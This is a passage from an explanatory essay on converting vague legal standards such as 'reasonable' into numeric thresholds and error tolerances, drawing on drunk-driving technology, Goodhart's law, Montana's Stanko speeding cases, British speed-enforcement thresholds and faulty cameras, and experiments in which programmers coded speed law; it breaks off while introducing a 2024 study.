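# Turning vague legal standards into numeric error tolerances for machines

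## How a vague legal standard becomes a number

Many laws impose duties using words that require judgement, such as "reasonable", "careful" or "appropriate". People apply these words case by case, and a judge or jury settles disagreements afterwards. Software that blocks a car from starting or screens a job application acts on quantities, so someone has to give it a number and say how often, or by how much, it may be wrong. Lawmakers faced the same task long before computers, whenever they wrote a speed limit or an alcohol limit. The methods they used and the mistakes they made also apply to machines.

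### Standards and rules

A legal standard is a norm that needs judgement to apply. A rule is a norm whose content lawmakers fix in advance. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, illustrates both with driving. A ban on exceeding 25 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on excessively high speeds in bad weather is a standard. To obey the rule a driver needs a speedometer. To obey the standard she needs a view of the rain and the road, and some idea of what a court would make of them. (Montana for some years in the 1990s gave drivers only a standard for daytime speed.)

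Juries use the best-known standard in American law, the reasonably prudent person test, to decide whether someone who caused an accident was negligent. They ask whether a reasonably prudent person would have acted as the defendant did. Sheppard (2021) points out in *The Reasonableness Machine* that the test is unclear in several ways. It produces many borderline cases, covers every sort of conduct, and leaves open which features make a decision reasonable and how much of each a person needs.

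*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) gives the usual economic explanation for why a legislature would choose a vague standard, treating the choice as one of timing. Somebody has to work out what the law requires in a given situation, and that work costs money whenever it happens. With a rule, lawmakers do it once, before anyone acts. With a standard, each person who wants to comply does some of it, and a court does it again in each dispute. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to use. If a rule costs C more to write, and each use of the standard costs s more than a use of the rule, the rule is cheaper once the number of uses passes C/s. Driving too fast happens constantly and in much the same way each time, so a numeric limit is worth the cost of writing it. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837 that Rane retells, a man ignored his neighbour's warnings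 about fire and built a chimney inside a haystack. A rule about that would have been used too rarely to recover its cost.

Kaplow adds that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to comply than people who must guess what a court will later decide a standard requires.

Sheppard's example of a snow law illustrates the work involved in writing a rule. A legislator who wants fewer falls on snowy pavements drafts an order requiring everyone whose land borders a pavement to clear it after a snowfall or pay $400. The draft is too harsh on an owner whose snow stops falling at two in the morning. It is too lenient on a busy street, where an owner can leave pedestrians to trample the snow away at their own risk. It also leaves "clear" undefined, so nobody knows whether a pavement with a film of ice counts. To fix these problems, the legislator has to learn about storms,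 about shovels and salt, and about how large a fine makes people buy shovels and salt.

Kaplow also separates timing from detail, which people often confuse. A rule can be crude, with one speed limit for all roads, or elaborate, with a different limit for every road, hour and type of weather. The complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct is in large part about crude rules. Computers make elaborate rules easier to apply, and some scholars expect algorithms eventually to issue a separate command for each driver in each situation.

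A programmer cannot leave the content of the law to be decided later, as Kaplow's lawmaker can. If a statute requires only "reasonable" conduct, whoever writes the software has to decide what that means before the machine acts, and so does the work of a rule-maker without having the authority to make rules. Sheppard sees a temptation for people who want to automate a standard. Because it permits several readings, they can pick the one that is easiest to compute, and the public is less likely to see this as a change in the law than if they had rewritten a rule.

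### Five steps from a standard to a test

Drunk driving is a good example because American regulators are still turning a vague standard into a number. In 2021 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and stops or limits the car. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains why the agency had not issued the requirement by February 2026, more than a year after the original deadline.

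The first step is to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what lawmakers care about. Congress was concerned with impairment, and the statute allows a system that monitors how a person drives and identifies whether he "may be impaired", one that detects blood alcohol at or above the legal limit, or a combination of the two. Blood alcohol is a relatively good proxy because NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a causal factor in 94% of crashes involving a driver at or over the limit. But a driver who is exhausted or has taken drugs can have a blood alcohol level of zero. Monitoring the driver would cover more kinds of impairment, but the signal would be harder to interpret. In a January 2024 notice, NHTSA listed the difficulty of telling alcohol, drowsiness and distraction apart among the unsolved problems.

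Inexpensive data can also lead to the wrong choice of proxy. Sheppard expects promoters of automation to be drawn to average conduct as the proxy for reasonable care because its development costs are comparatively low. Rane objects that average people sometimes text while driving, which a reasonable person does not do. I think this objection is decisive only against the crudest version of the proxy.

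The next step is to choose how to measure the proxy. Nobody can draw blood in a moving car, so developers work on sensors that read breath or shine light into the skin of a fingertip. The statute requires the measurement to be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car, and no production car could yet do this. The regulator also needs its own measurement to check the carmaker's. American law requires a test procedure objective enough that a manufacturer certifying a car can know for certain whether it will pass, so a requirement that the sensor be "reasonably accurate" would be too vague. NHTSA has therefore built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, to give every car the same input.

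The next step is to set the threshold, the value at which a legal or technical consequence begins. Congress referred to the existing limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood (usually written as 0.08%). That figure is still disputed. The *Prevent Impaired Driving Advocacy Toolkit* (2026) from AAA, the American motorists' association, recommends that state laws set the limit at 0.05%. Danger doesn't jump suddenly at either value, so the evidence can inform the choice but can't settle it.

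After setting the threshold, someone has to decide how much error to allow and what happens when the machine reports a value over the line. These two decisions depend on each other. A warning light may come on wrongly now and then without much harm, while a car that wrongly refuses to start can strand a sober driver at night. NHTSA thinks that keeping a parked car from moving is likely to work well, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane may have serious unintended consequences. The legal consequence can also vary. Under a "per se" alcohol law, the reading itself establishes the offence, however well the person drove. A legislature could instead let the reading create a presumption, which holds unless someone proves otherwise, or treat it only as a reason for an officer to investigate further.

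### Three tolerances

"Tolerance" has three meanings in this field, and confusing them leads to real mistakes. The figures in this passage are invented.

Measurement tolerance is how far off a measuring device or test may be. With a tolerance of 0.005 in either direction, a sensor can read 0.082 for a driver whose true blood alcohol level is 0.078. Enforcement tolerance is how far past a legal limit someone can go before authorities act. A prosecutor who brings no charges below 0.09 allows a tolerance of 0.01, although the legal limit is still 0.08. Performance tolerance is how often or how badly a product or system may fail, such as missing one drunk driver in every hundred.

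These tolerances are easy to confuse because one is often the reason for another. The prosecutor may overlook the first 0.01 because sensors are imprecise. She may also do it because the courts are full, in which case a better sensor gives her no reason to change. An engineer who mistakes her leniency for part of the law will build a machine that breaks the law by design. A system whose sensor is accurate to within 0.005 on every reading can still misclassify many people if many of those it tests have levels close to the limit.

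### What moving a threshold does

A false positive flags a case that should have passed, and a false negative passes a case that should have been flagged. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases it clears. Suppose a laboratory compares three settings of a sensor on 1,000 drivers, of whom 100 are over the legal limit and 900 are under it.

| Sensor reading that blocks the car | False negatives (of 100 over the limit) | False positives (of 900 under it) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
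|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 3 | 90 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.08 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.09 | 25 | 9 | 75% | 99% |

Better technology could reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. Going from 0.08 to 0.07 catches 7 more drivers over the limit and blocks 45 more who are under it, which is worthwhile only if a missed driver is at least 6.4 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. Going from 0.09 to 0.08 catches 15 more and wrongly blocks 36 more, so the ratio needed is only 2.4. Someone who thinks a missed driver is 4 times as bad should choose 0.08, and someone who thinks it is 10 times as bad should choose 0.07. The laboratory can supply every figure in the table, but this ratio is a judgement about how to weigh danger on the road against interference with people who have done nothing wrong.

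The rarity of true cases matters as much as the quality of the sensor. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and officials estimate that there were 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of wrong outcomes a year. That seems too low, since one error in every thousand trips comes to about 227 million. If sensitivity and specificity were both 99.9%, and each episode were one trip, the technology would miss about 127,000 impaired trips and wrongly restrict about 227 million others. Nearly two-thirds of its interventions would affect drivers who were not impaired. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to such accuracy.

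The 90% sensitivity in the table is uncertain because it comes from only 100 drivers, and another hundred would probably give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed from the data by a method that covers the true value at a stated rate, often 95%. Here the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. With 10,000 drivers over the limit and the same share caught, it would shrink to between 89.4% and 90.6%. Suppose a regulation demands a sensitivity of at least 85%. The sensor passes if officials use the measured 90%, but fails if they use the lower end of the first interval. If the regulator doesn't specify which figure counts, whoever runs the test partly decides how strict the threshold is.

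### Goodhart's law

Once people know the number, they adjust their behavior, and the proxy may stop tracking what it stood for. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart coined the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had begun to set policy by whichever measure of the money supply had moved most steadily with national income, and the relationship then broke down most severely for the measures they had chosen. A statistical regularity, Goodhart said, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997),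 by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which is about audit in British universities.

Both wordings blur a distinction that matters for law, between gaming a proxy and relying on it too much in good faith. A proxy can fail without anyone cheating, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this happens. In the simplest, the measured score equals the true quality plus random noise. An authority that selects the highest scores then selects partly for luck, and the winners' true quality will on average be lower than their scores. A relationship can also break down outside the range in which people observed it, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register. Or the authority's own intervention can weaken the link. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises marks on two different exams, and a pupil's mark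 on one then becomes a worse predictor of their mark on the other. None of these failures involves gaming, which requires another party who has different aims and knowingly exploits the measure.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied a target for English ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the government tied the target to published ratings, some services managed only 40%. By the end of the first year under the ratings, the worst reached nearly 70%. Inspectors then found that a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Those services' records showed a spike in calls at eight minutes, where accurate records would have shown an uneven decline. Critics also alleged that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would improve the average without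 falsifying any records, but at the expense of longer waits for rural patients.

Bevan and Hood distinguish "honest triers", who share the authority's goals and do not manipulate their data, from "reactive gamers", who also share the goals but game the target when they have reason and opportunity. They suspect that targets turn honest triers into reactive gamers, as honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. The authority cannot tell from the reported figures alone which kind it is dealing with or how much of the improvement is real, so it needs other evidence. Official returns for emergency departments in 2004/05 showed 96% of patients seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported the same. Such a gap does not prove fraud, since poor record-keeping can also produce one, but an auditor can use it to decide where to look. If the problem is honest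 over-reliance on the proxy, an audit of the records will find nothing wrong, and the authority has to test the proxy against the goal again.

### Five questions for any number

The steps above leave five things to ask wherever a number stands in for a legal standard.

1. What evidence produced it? A threshold may come from experiments, from a survey of existing practice, from a political bargain, or from an earlier law that someone copied.
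2. What does it measure, compared with what the law protects? Blood alcohol comes close to dangerous driving but leaves out fatigue, and an eight-minute response says little about whether the patient lived.
3. Is it conclusive, a presumption, or only a trigger for inquiry? Bevan and Hood borrow an image for this from earlier writers, who found most indicators to be "tin openers rather than dials": they give people a reason to look inside, and no reading to rely on.
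4. Does it vary with conditions? A limit of 25 miles per hour is the same in sunshine and on ice, unless lawmakers have paid for a more elaborate rule.
5. Who can revise it? A legislature, an agency, a court, a private standards body and a software company differ in how fast they can change a number, and in whether anyone affected by it can make them do so.

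## Speed limits in Montana and police tolerance in Britain

Speeding is the textbook case for a fixed number, but Montana had no general daytime speed limit for more than three years in the 1990s. When Congress repealed the federal speed limits in late 1995, the state fell back on a 1955 law. Although Montanans called it the "basic rule", it was a legal standard in the sense used here, because it told people to drive no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. Drivers had to consider the traffic, the brakes and weight of the vehicle, the grade, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

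### Eighty-five miles per hour on Highway 200

The Montana Supreme Court ended this arrangement in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). At about eight on a Sunday morning in March 1996, highway patrolman Kenneth Breidenbach followed Stanko's car for about eight miles and clocked it at a steady 85 miles per hour (mph). The car was a nearly new Camaro, a sports car, with tyres that looked unused. The road was dry and almost empty, but it was narrow, with hills, curves, occasional frost heaves and no shoulders.

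Breidenbach ticketed Stanko because he thought 85 mph was unsafe there. At trial he gave no opinion on what speed would have been safe, and he found no fault with Stanko's driving apart from the speed. Stanko testified that he drove 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident. Two juries convicted him, the second after he appealed for a new trial.

When the case reached the state's highest court, the judges asked the Attorney General, Joseph Mazurek, what speed would have been reasonable, and he could not give a number. One judge then asked at what speed a driver could be sure of obeying the law in a new car with good brakes and steering, on a clear day, with a dry road and light traffic. Mazurek said it depended on the place, on an officer's discretion and on the driver's own judgement. The judge asked whether that meant he just didn't know. "You don't know," Mazurek replied, "but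 you have a lot of good guidance provided in the statute." About 190 officers patrolled the state's roads, and nobody had given them guidelines on when a speed became unlawful.

### Void for vagueness

American courts can strike down a criminal statute as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people cannot understand what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries too little guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the United States Supreme Court called guidance the more important requirement. The Montana court applied the doctrine under the due process clause of the state's constitution.

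A defendant can argue that a statute is vague as applied to what he did, or that it is vague on its face, which would void it for everyone. Someone whose conduct the statute clearly covers may not make the broader argument, so the court first had to decide whether 85 mph on that road was clearly unlawful. Four of the seven justices thought it was not, and they held the speed provision void on its face.

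On the first demand, the majority wrote that the average motorist would have no idea how fast he could go without breaking the law. On the second, the statute left officers, judges and juries to decide case by case how fast was too fast. Its list of conditions did not fix this, because the legislature had not said how much each one counted. On Stanko's road, some conditions supported a higher speed and others a lower one. Weighing them would require calculating sight distance and stopping distance for the particular car. Highway engineers do that work before they put up a sign, and the majority thought neither drivers nor patrol officers were qualified to do it.

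Stanko's own case shows how hard the calculation is. At 85 mph a car covers about 125 feet a second. Breidenbach stayed two to three seconds behind the Camaro and never lost sight of it, so the view along the road was open for at least 249 to 374 feet, which the majority listed among the good conditions. But a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 g, needs about 530 feet to stop from 85 mph. Unless Stanko could see much farther than the patrolman's evidence proves, he could not have stopped for a tractor just out of sight. This supports the patrolman's opinion of the speed, but it also supports the majority's position on notice, since few people could do this calculation while driving.

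Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, dissented on the facts. He described steep hills, sharp curves and ranch roads from which farm vehicles might appear, and concluded that 85 mph was so clearly unreasonable there that Stanko had no standing to challenge the statute on its face. Chief Justice Turnage, dissenting separately, wrote that the law had been in force since 1955 and that other drivers had apparently understood it for forty-three years. But drivers also had a numeric federal limit from 1974 to 1995, about half of that time, which weakens his argument.

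The day after this ruling, the court decided a second *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) and upheld Stanko's convictions for reckless driving. Officers had clocked him at 117 mph in August 1996 and at 121 mph that October, both times as he came over the crest of a hill on a narrow road. The reckless driving statute forbids driving in "willful or wanton disregard" for safety, which, like "reasonable and proper", sets no number. This time Stanko argued only that the words were vague as applied to him, and the court held that he had failed to show that he could not have understood that his conduct was forbidden. It also stressed that both officers had charged him for the combination of his speed, the hill and the road.

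The majority added that at some point speed alone might be reckless. Justice Trieweiler, who had written the previous day's opinion, objected, asking whether the reckless speed was the same in a 1998 Porsche as in a 1981 Dodge, and the same at night as by day. Together, the two judgments suggest that a vague law still gives drivers adequate warning when their conduct is far over any plausible limit, but not when it is close to the limit, where they most need it.

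Striking the provision down for everyone had the drawback that the state could no longer use it even against very fast drivers. A week later, in *State v. Leuchtman*, the state argued that anybody driving faster than 100 mph should know it is prohibited. The Montana Supreme Court (1998) said it need not decide the point, because it had already held the provision void.

### A number above the old wording

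Numeric limits took effect in May 1999. The Associated Press reported limits of 75 mph on interstate highways and, on most two-lane roads, 70 mph by day and 65 mph at night. Support for fixed limits had been growing before the ruling, partly because road deaths had risen and Montana had begun to attract drivers who wanted to see how fast their cars would go.

Montana's road deaths don't clearly show that removing the daytime limit made driving more dangerous. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all*, from January 1999, gives 215 deaths in 1995, 198 in 1996, 261 in 1997 (265 according to the Associated Press) and at least 223 in 1998. The first full year without the limit, 1996, had the fewest deaths. A Montana State University study found no major correlation between rising speeds and either deaths or accident rates per mile. *The Legendary Montanabahn*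 (Brown, 2015) attributes the end of the old law more to its vagueness, and to the nuisance of having no limit, than to safety.

The court's reasoning did not favor 75 mph over 70 or 80, because any posted figure would have met the objection about notice. The legislature has since raised the interstate limit to 80 mph. When Brown wrote, lawmakers were considering a bill to make that change and increase fines.

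The new law kept the old standard for speeds below the numeric limits. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2003) gives the numeric limits first, and a later subsection requires everyone, subject to those maximums, to drive at a reduced speed "no greater than is reasonable and prudent under the conditions". *Speed restrictions* (2023) has the same requirement below the 80 mph limit. Both versions drop the vehicle's brakes and weight from the old list of conditions and add visibility and weather.

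This answers the question that Mazurek could not. A driver on a dry, empty interstate on a clear day can be sure that driving at the posted limit is legal, because the code makes that limit the maximum unless a special hazard requires a lower speed. In fog, the driver and the officer still have to use judgement. The legislature set a number for common conditions and left to judgement those too varied to list. A driver ticketed for going 60 mph on ice could still complain, as Stanko did, that the law gave him no number, but the ice itself is some warning.

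The code defines "daytime" as half an hour before sunrise to half an hour after sunset. It also lets a driver overtaking on a two-lane road exceed the limit by 10 mph, though by 2023 lawmakers had restricted this to marked passing zones. The extra 10 mph is part of the law, not an enforcement tolerance, so a driver who uses it properly commits no offence.

### Thirty-five in a thirty zone

British drivers have numeric speed limits almost everywhere, so the uncertainty is about how far they can exceed the limit before police act. Hatton (2025) sets out those thresholds in *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences*, a public document written on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's police forces. The guidance is meant to make forces broadly consistent, but it is not binding, and chief constables can set local policy.

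British speed enforcement has two tolerances, one for the camera and one for the police. A type-approved camera, one whose model the government has tested and accepted, may read at most 2 mph too high, or 3% too high at speeds above 66 mph. The police normally take no action beyond words of advice until a driver reaches a set speed above the limit. In every row of Hatton's table, that speed equals the limit plus 10% plus 2 mph. The guidance lists the speeds but doesn't state the formula or give evidence for it.

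| Speed shown by the device | 30 mph limit | 70 mph limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as the device tolerance | 32 mph | 73 mph |
| Awareness course or fixed penalty from | 35 mph | 79 mph |
| Awareness course possible up to | 42 mph | 86 mph |
| Court summons from | 50 mph | 96 mph |

At the 30 mph limit, 10% is 3 mph, and another 2 mph brings the threshold to 35. The device may read up to 2 mph high, so a reading of 35 means the car was doing at least 33. A reading of 33 or 34 also proves the driver was speeding, but the police will normally let it pass. At the 70 mph limit, 10% is 7 mph and the threshold is 79. The permitted device error at 70 is 2.1 mph, which gives 72.1, and the table rounds this up to 73. Any reading from 73 to 78 therefore proves an offence that will normally go unpunished.

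Measurement error accounts for 2 mph of the 5 mph margin in a 30 mph zone and about 3 mph of the 9 mph margin in a 70 mph zone, and the rest is leniency. Hatton acknowledges in the guidance that police could enforce down to the device tolerances, and presents the thresholds as a transparent way to allow some deviation from the posted limit. Anyone who automates speeding tickets has to choose among these numbers, as programmers discovered in one experiment on writing law as code.

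What happens to a driver also depends on these thresholds. A speed awareness course, a short lesson on road safety, replaces prosecution, and a driver who has taken one within the past three years cannot take another. A fixed penalty brings a fine and three penalty points on the licence. The guidance also lets police prosecute below the thresholds, case by case, so a driver at 34 mph in a 30 zone can predict fairly well what the police will do but is not legally entitled to that treatment.

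### How drivers treat a known threshold

Hatton concedes that publishing the thresholds created what the guidance calls a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers now understand that they are unlikely to face action below 35 mph in a 30 zone or 68 mph in a 60 zone. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, in which drivers adopted as a target a threshold that was meant to help the police sort cases.

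Police in New Zealand made a similar observation, but in 2021 they removed the speed threshold from their guidance to reinforce that the posted limit is the maximum. In reply to an information request, they said that they apply no operational tolerance for measurement uncertainty. Technicians calibrate each device every year and calculate its uncertainty, but an infringement notice gives the recorded speed. The police also mentioned a 2020 draft memo, according to which some motorists had interpreted earlier camera settings as an informal tolerance.

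Without any allowance, a device that reads 2 km/h high would show a person driving at exactly 50 km/h in a 50 zone as doing 52, and an innocent driver could receive a notice. The British table avoids this problem. New Zealand probably still applies a margin in practice, since officers kept their discretion and a staff notice from 2021 refers to "detection levels" at which safety cameras operate. But it removed the guidance that drivers could use as a target. That may keep speeds closer to the limit, but it also makes it harder for drivers to tell whether officers in different towns treat people alike.

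This secrecy is less troubling than Montana's vagueness was. A New Zealand driver who doesn't know the detection level can avoid a ticket by keeping a little under the posted limit, whereas Stanko had no posted limit to keep under. Fair notice requires that people can find out what is forbidden, not that the police announce how much forbidden conduct they will overlook. The better argument for publishing a threshold is equal treatment, since people could then check whether the police apply it to everyone.

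Some drivers may also take less care once they have a number. Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* (2003) quotes the writer Walter Kirn, who said he had driven more consciously than ever under Montana's vague law. After the state set a limit of 75 mph, he treated it as "a new minimum", in rain as well as sun. Kirn's account is one person's recollection, the British and New Zealand remarks are police officials' impressions, and none of them includes speed measurements. Better evidence would compare recorded speeds before and after a police force published its thresholds, and check whether cars bunched just below 35 mph, as ambulance response times bunched at eight minutes.

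### What a camera leaves out

Speed cameras detect a large majority of British speeding offences, and Hatton observes that by their nature they do not account for mitigating factors. A police officer at the roadside can consider these factors, and the guidance suggests that the officer might send a driver to court for a fairly low speed near a school at certain times of day, or when vulnerable people are close to the car. The same speed during school holidays, or on a well-lit road in fair weather, might merit only advice.

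British procedure restores some of this judgement after the camera has recorded a car. The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022), which sets the technical conditions for approval, requires a person to verify each record from an unattended camera. The reviewing system must also let an officer consider extenuating circumstances before deciding whether to prosecute. But the reviewer sees only images and data, and the review serves mainly to spare drivers whom the camera caught. If the camera starts recording at 35 mph, the reviewer never sees a car that passes a school at 34.

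Discretion leaves room for bias. In his reckless driving appeal, Stanko claimed that the state had singled him out for his beliefs and political views. The court rejected this because both officers testified that they had not known who was driving when they stopped the cars. A camera's measurement does not depend on who is driving, so no one has to testify to that. This removes one opportunity for bias, but it does not guarantee equal treatment, because officials choose where to place cameras and chief constables may set different thresholds.

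For ordinary speeding this seems a good trade. The offence is common, the usual penalty is modest, and a driver can avoid it by watching the speedometer. The loss is greatest where a lawful or tolerated speed is dangerous, but both places still have non-numeric standards for those cases. Montana has the "reasonable and prudent" clause, and the Montana Code Annotated's *Reckless driving* (2023) still uses "willful or wanton disregard" without a number. British police can charge careless or dangerous driving. Someone has to notice how a person drove before these standards can be enforced, so they protect the public less where cameras have replaced patrols.

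### When the camera has the wrong limit

A tolerance for errors in the speed reading does not correct errors in the limit the camera applies. On some English motorways and major roads, the limit varies with traffic, and overhead signs display it while cameras enforce it. In December 2025 the government disclosed that some cameras had been lagging behind their signs. Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), a law firm's commentary, gives an example: the sign changes from 40 to 50 mph, a driver speeds up to 50, and the camera, still set to 40, reads the speed correctly but records an offence the driver did not commit.

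The handbook's other safeguard, a second independent speed measurement, would not catch this fault. The system must reject a case if the two measurements differ by more than 10%, but both can be 50 mph while the system compares them with the wrong limit. The handbook does require a camera linked to variable signs to record direct evidence of the limit on display and how long it had been in force. The upgrade that introduced the fault began in 2019, before that edition of the handbook appeared.

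When a limit drops, drivers need a few seconds to slow down, so fair enforcement needs a tolerance in time as well as in speed. The police chiefs' table has no figure for time. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a ministerial statement of 16 December 2025, Lightwood said some drivers had not had enough time to respond to a change.

Lightwood put the number of wrong activations since 2021 at about 2,650 out of some 6 million on the affected cameras, or roughly one in 2,300. Many engineers would accept that rate as a performance tolerance, but the police could not, because they had to be able to defend each case. They cancelled all ongoing prosecutions, whether or not the fault had affected them. Irwin Mitchell also counts more than 36,000 cancelled awareness courses, over thirteen for every wrong activation. The government promised to refund fines and remove penalty points.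 In January 2026, a minister suggested that drivers might also claim for losses they could prove, such as higher insurance premiums, according to Sky News' *Thousands more speeding cases could be overturned due to faulty cameras* (2026).

The fault came to light when Avon and Somerset Police flagged a single case in January 2025, according to Auto Express, which reported that people at first thought the problem was confined to one place on the M5 motorway. National Highways, the government company that runs these roads, told the transport department in September, after a challenge to a speeding offence. By 13 October it had found that the problem was national, and four days later it told its supplier to stop sending the data to police. Ministers did not tell the public until December, so wrongly accused drivers waited another two months to learn what had happened. Lightwood said ministers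 had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement and risk affecting how people drove before a solution was ready.

The Department for Transport appointed one of its own non-executive directors, Tracey Westall, to lead an independent review. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026), a critical blog post from October, found that the repair was still not in place a year after ministers learned of the national fault. It quotes an answer from the roads minister, Justin Madders, describing 154 cameras that cover 440 miles, which is 10% of the main road network but only about 0.2% of all roads in England. The review appeared in November, along with news of a further problem. It identified ten missed opportunities to deal with the original fault, according to *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026).

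Ireland had a similar failure involving far fewer devices. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reports the state auditor's finding that faults in two static cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, along with hundreds of thousands of euro in fines and the associated penalty points.

In Britain, the Home Office has withdrawn its approval of the HADECS3X speed camera, and all 154 cameras are now switched off, according to *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026). Courts admit a camera's record as evidence of speeding only if the government has approved the model, so prosecutors can't use even an accurate reading from these cameras.

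## Experiments in which programmers wrote law as code

A roadside camera usually measures a car once, as it passes. A car's own computer records its speed for the whole journey, and a government with access to that record could issue tickets without any cameras. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti studied what happens when programmers write the software for this. Hartzog taught law at Samford University in Alabama, and the other three taught at West Point, the United States Military Academy. They called their paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

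### Fifty-two programs for one commute

The researchers asked 52 third-year computer science students at West Point to automate the enforcement of speed limits, according to *We Robot Conference* (2013), Robohub's report on the meeting where they presented the work. The students received speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of realistic speed limits that the researchers had put together by hand. Each student had two weeks to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

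The students worked from different instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another had to follow the law's intent, which left room to tolerate minor infractions. A third received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy and the researchers also explained aloud.

All the programs used the same exact figures for the car's speed and the speed limit. *Strict-ish liability?*, an ethics blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, reports that the number of tickets still ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students in the letter-of-the-law group found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that American police usually allow drivers to exceed the limit by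 5 to 10 mph.

The researchers attributed the variation to the assumptions and legal interpretations the programmers had to make. They wrote that a finished program treats every driver alike but applies its programmer's reading of the law, and reasonable programmers read the law differently. They thought a legislature or police authority could limit the variation by drafting a specification and testing the software rigorously.

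Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Everyone said no, except one student who would accept it if she could build in a secret exception for herself. Apparently the students had not written programs that enforced the speed limit in a way they thought was fair, even though nothing in the data stopped them.

The experiment used one car and one set of student programmers, and nobody had to pay the tickets or could appeal them. A company with lawyers and paying customers might produce less extreme programs. The programs also had no information about the driver's reasons or the state of the road. Sousa e Silva (2016), in *Robot Law*, a review of the book that later included the experiment, notes that automated enforcement of this kind may ignore relevant factors that nobody expected. The missing information cannot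 explain the spread in the results, though, because all 52 programs lacked the same information.

### Twenty seconds in a 30 mph zone

A short invented example shows where the differences come from. A car drives through a 30 mph zone while its computer records the speed once a second for twenty seconds:

29, 31, 32, 31, 30, 32, 34, 36, 37, 36, 33, 30, 29, 32, 35, 36, 34, 31, 30, 28

| When the program issues a ticket | Tickets |
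|---|---|
| For every reading above 30 | 14 |
| For every unbroken run of readings above 30 | 3 |
| The same, but runs less than five seconds apart count as one | 1 |
| For every unbroken run at 33 or more | 2 |
| For every unbroken run at 35 or more | 2 |
| For every unbroken run at 35 or more that lasts at least three readings | 1 |
| For every unbroken run at 40 or more | 0 |

One programmer could defend the program that issues three tickets because the driver broke the limit, returned to it and broke it again. Another could defend the program that issues one ticket for three consecutive readings of 35 or more, because it uses the threshold that British police publish and ignores brief excesses that a driver may not notice. Both programmers read the speed limit correctly and made no arithmetic errors.

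The most important choice here is what counts as one offence. Shay and her colleagues' programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or whether consecutive readings formed a single one. If every reading counts, the total depends on the equipment, and a sensor that records ten times a second would turn 14 tickets into about 140. Treating consecutive readings as one offence avoids this, but someone who drives at a steady 45 mph for all twenty seconds then gets one ticket, while the driver in the example, who never exceeds 37, gets three, because a new offence begins each time the driver returns to the limit and then exceeds it again.

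A patrol officer seldom has to decide how many offences a speeding driver has committed, because he measures the speed and stops the car, which ends the offence. Lawmakers who expected officers to enforce a speed limit therefore had little reason to say how many offences a driver commits by speeding for twenty seconds.

The row that starts at 33 allows only for a device that reads up to 2 mph too high, as British cameras may, while the thresholds of 35 and 40 add leniency. Error matters more when a program counts each run of readings over the limit as one offence, because a car travelling at about 30 can produce readings that alternate between 30 and 31, and each rise to 31 would start a new offence.

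The minimum of three readings is a tolerance in time. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, a later article by Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), reports that red-light cameras already have one, often a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes. The four researchers recommend that a government that automates one stage of enforcement, such as detection, should deliberately keep human involvement and delay in another, such as the decision to punish. A human reviewer could cancel 13 of the 14 tickets in the example, but different reviewers would cancel different numbers unless someone had told them what counted as one offence.

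### A bankruptcy law in one afternoon

The programmers in the speeding experiment had no legal training. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pairing programmers with law students would help. The researchers recruited 19 advanced students or recent graduates in computing and six upper-level law students at the University of Michigan. Five of the computing participants worked alone, eight worked in pairs with each other, and six each worked with a law student, making 15 teams.

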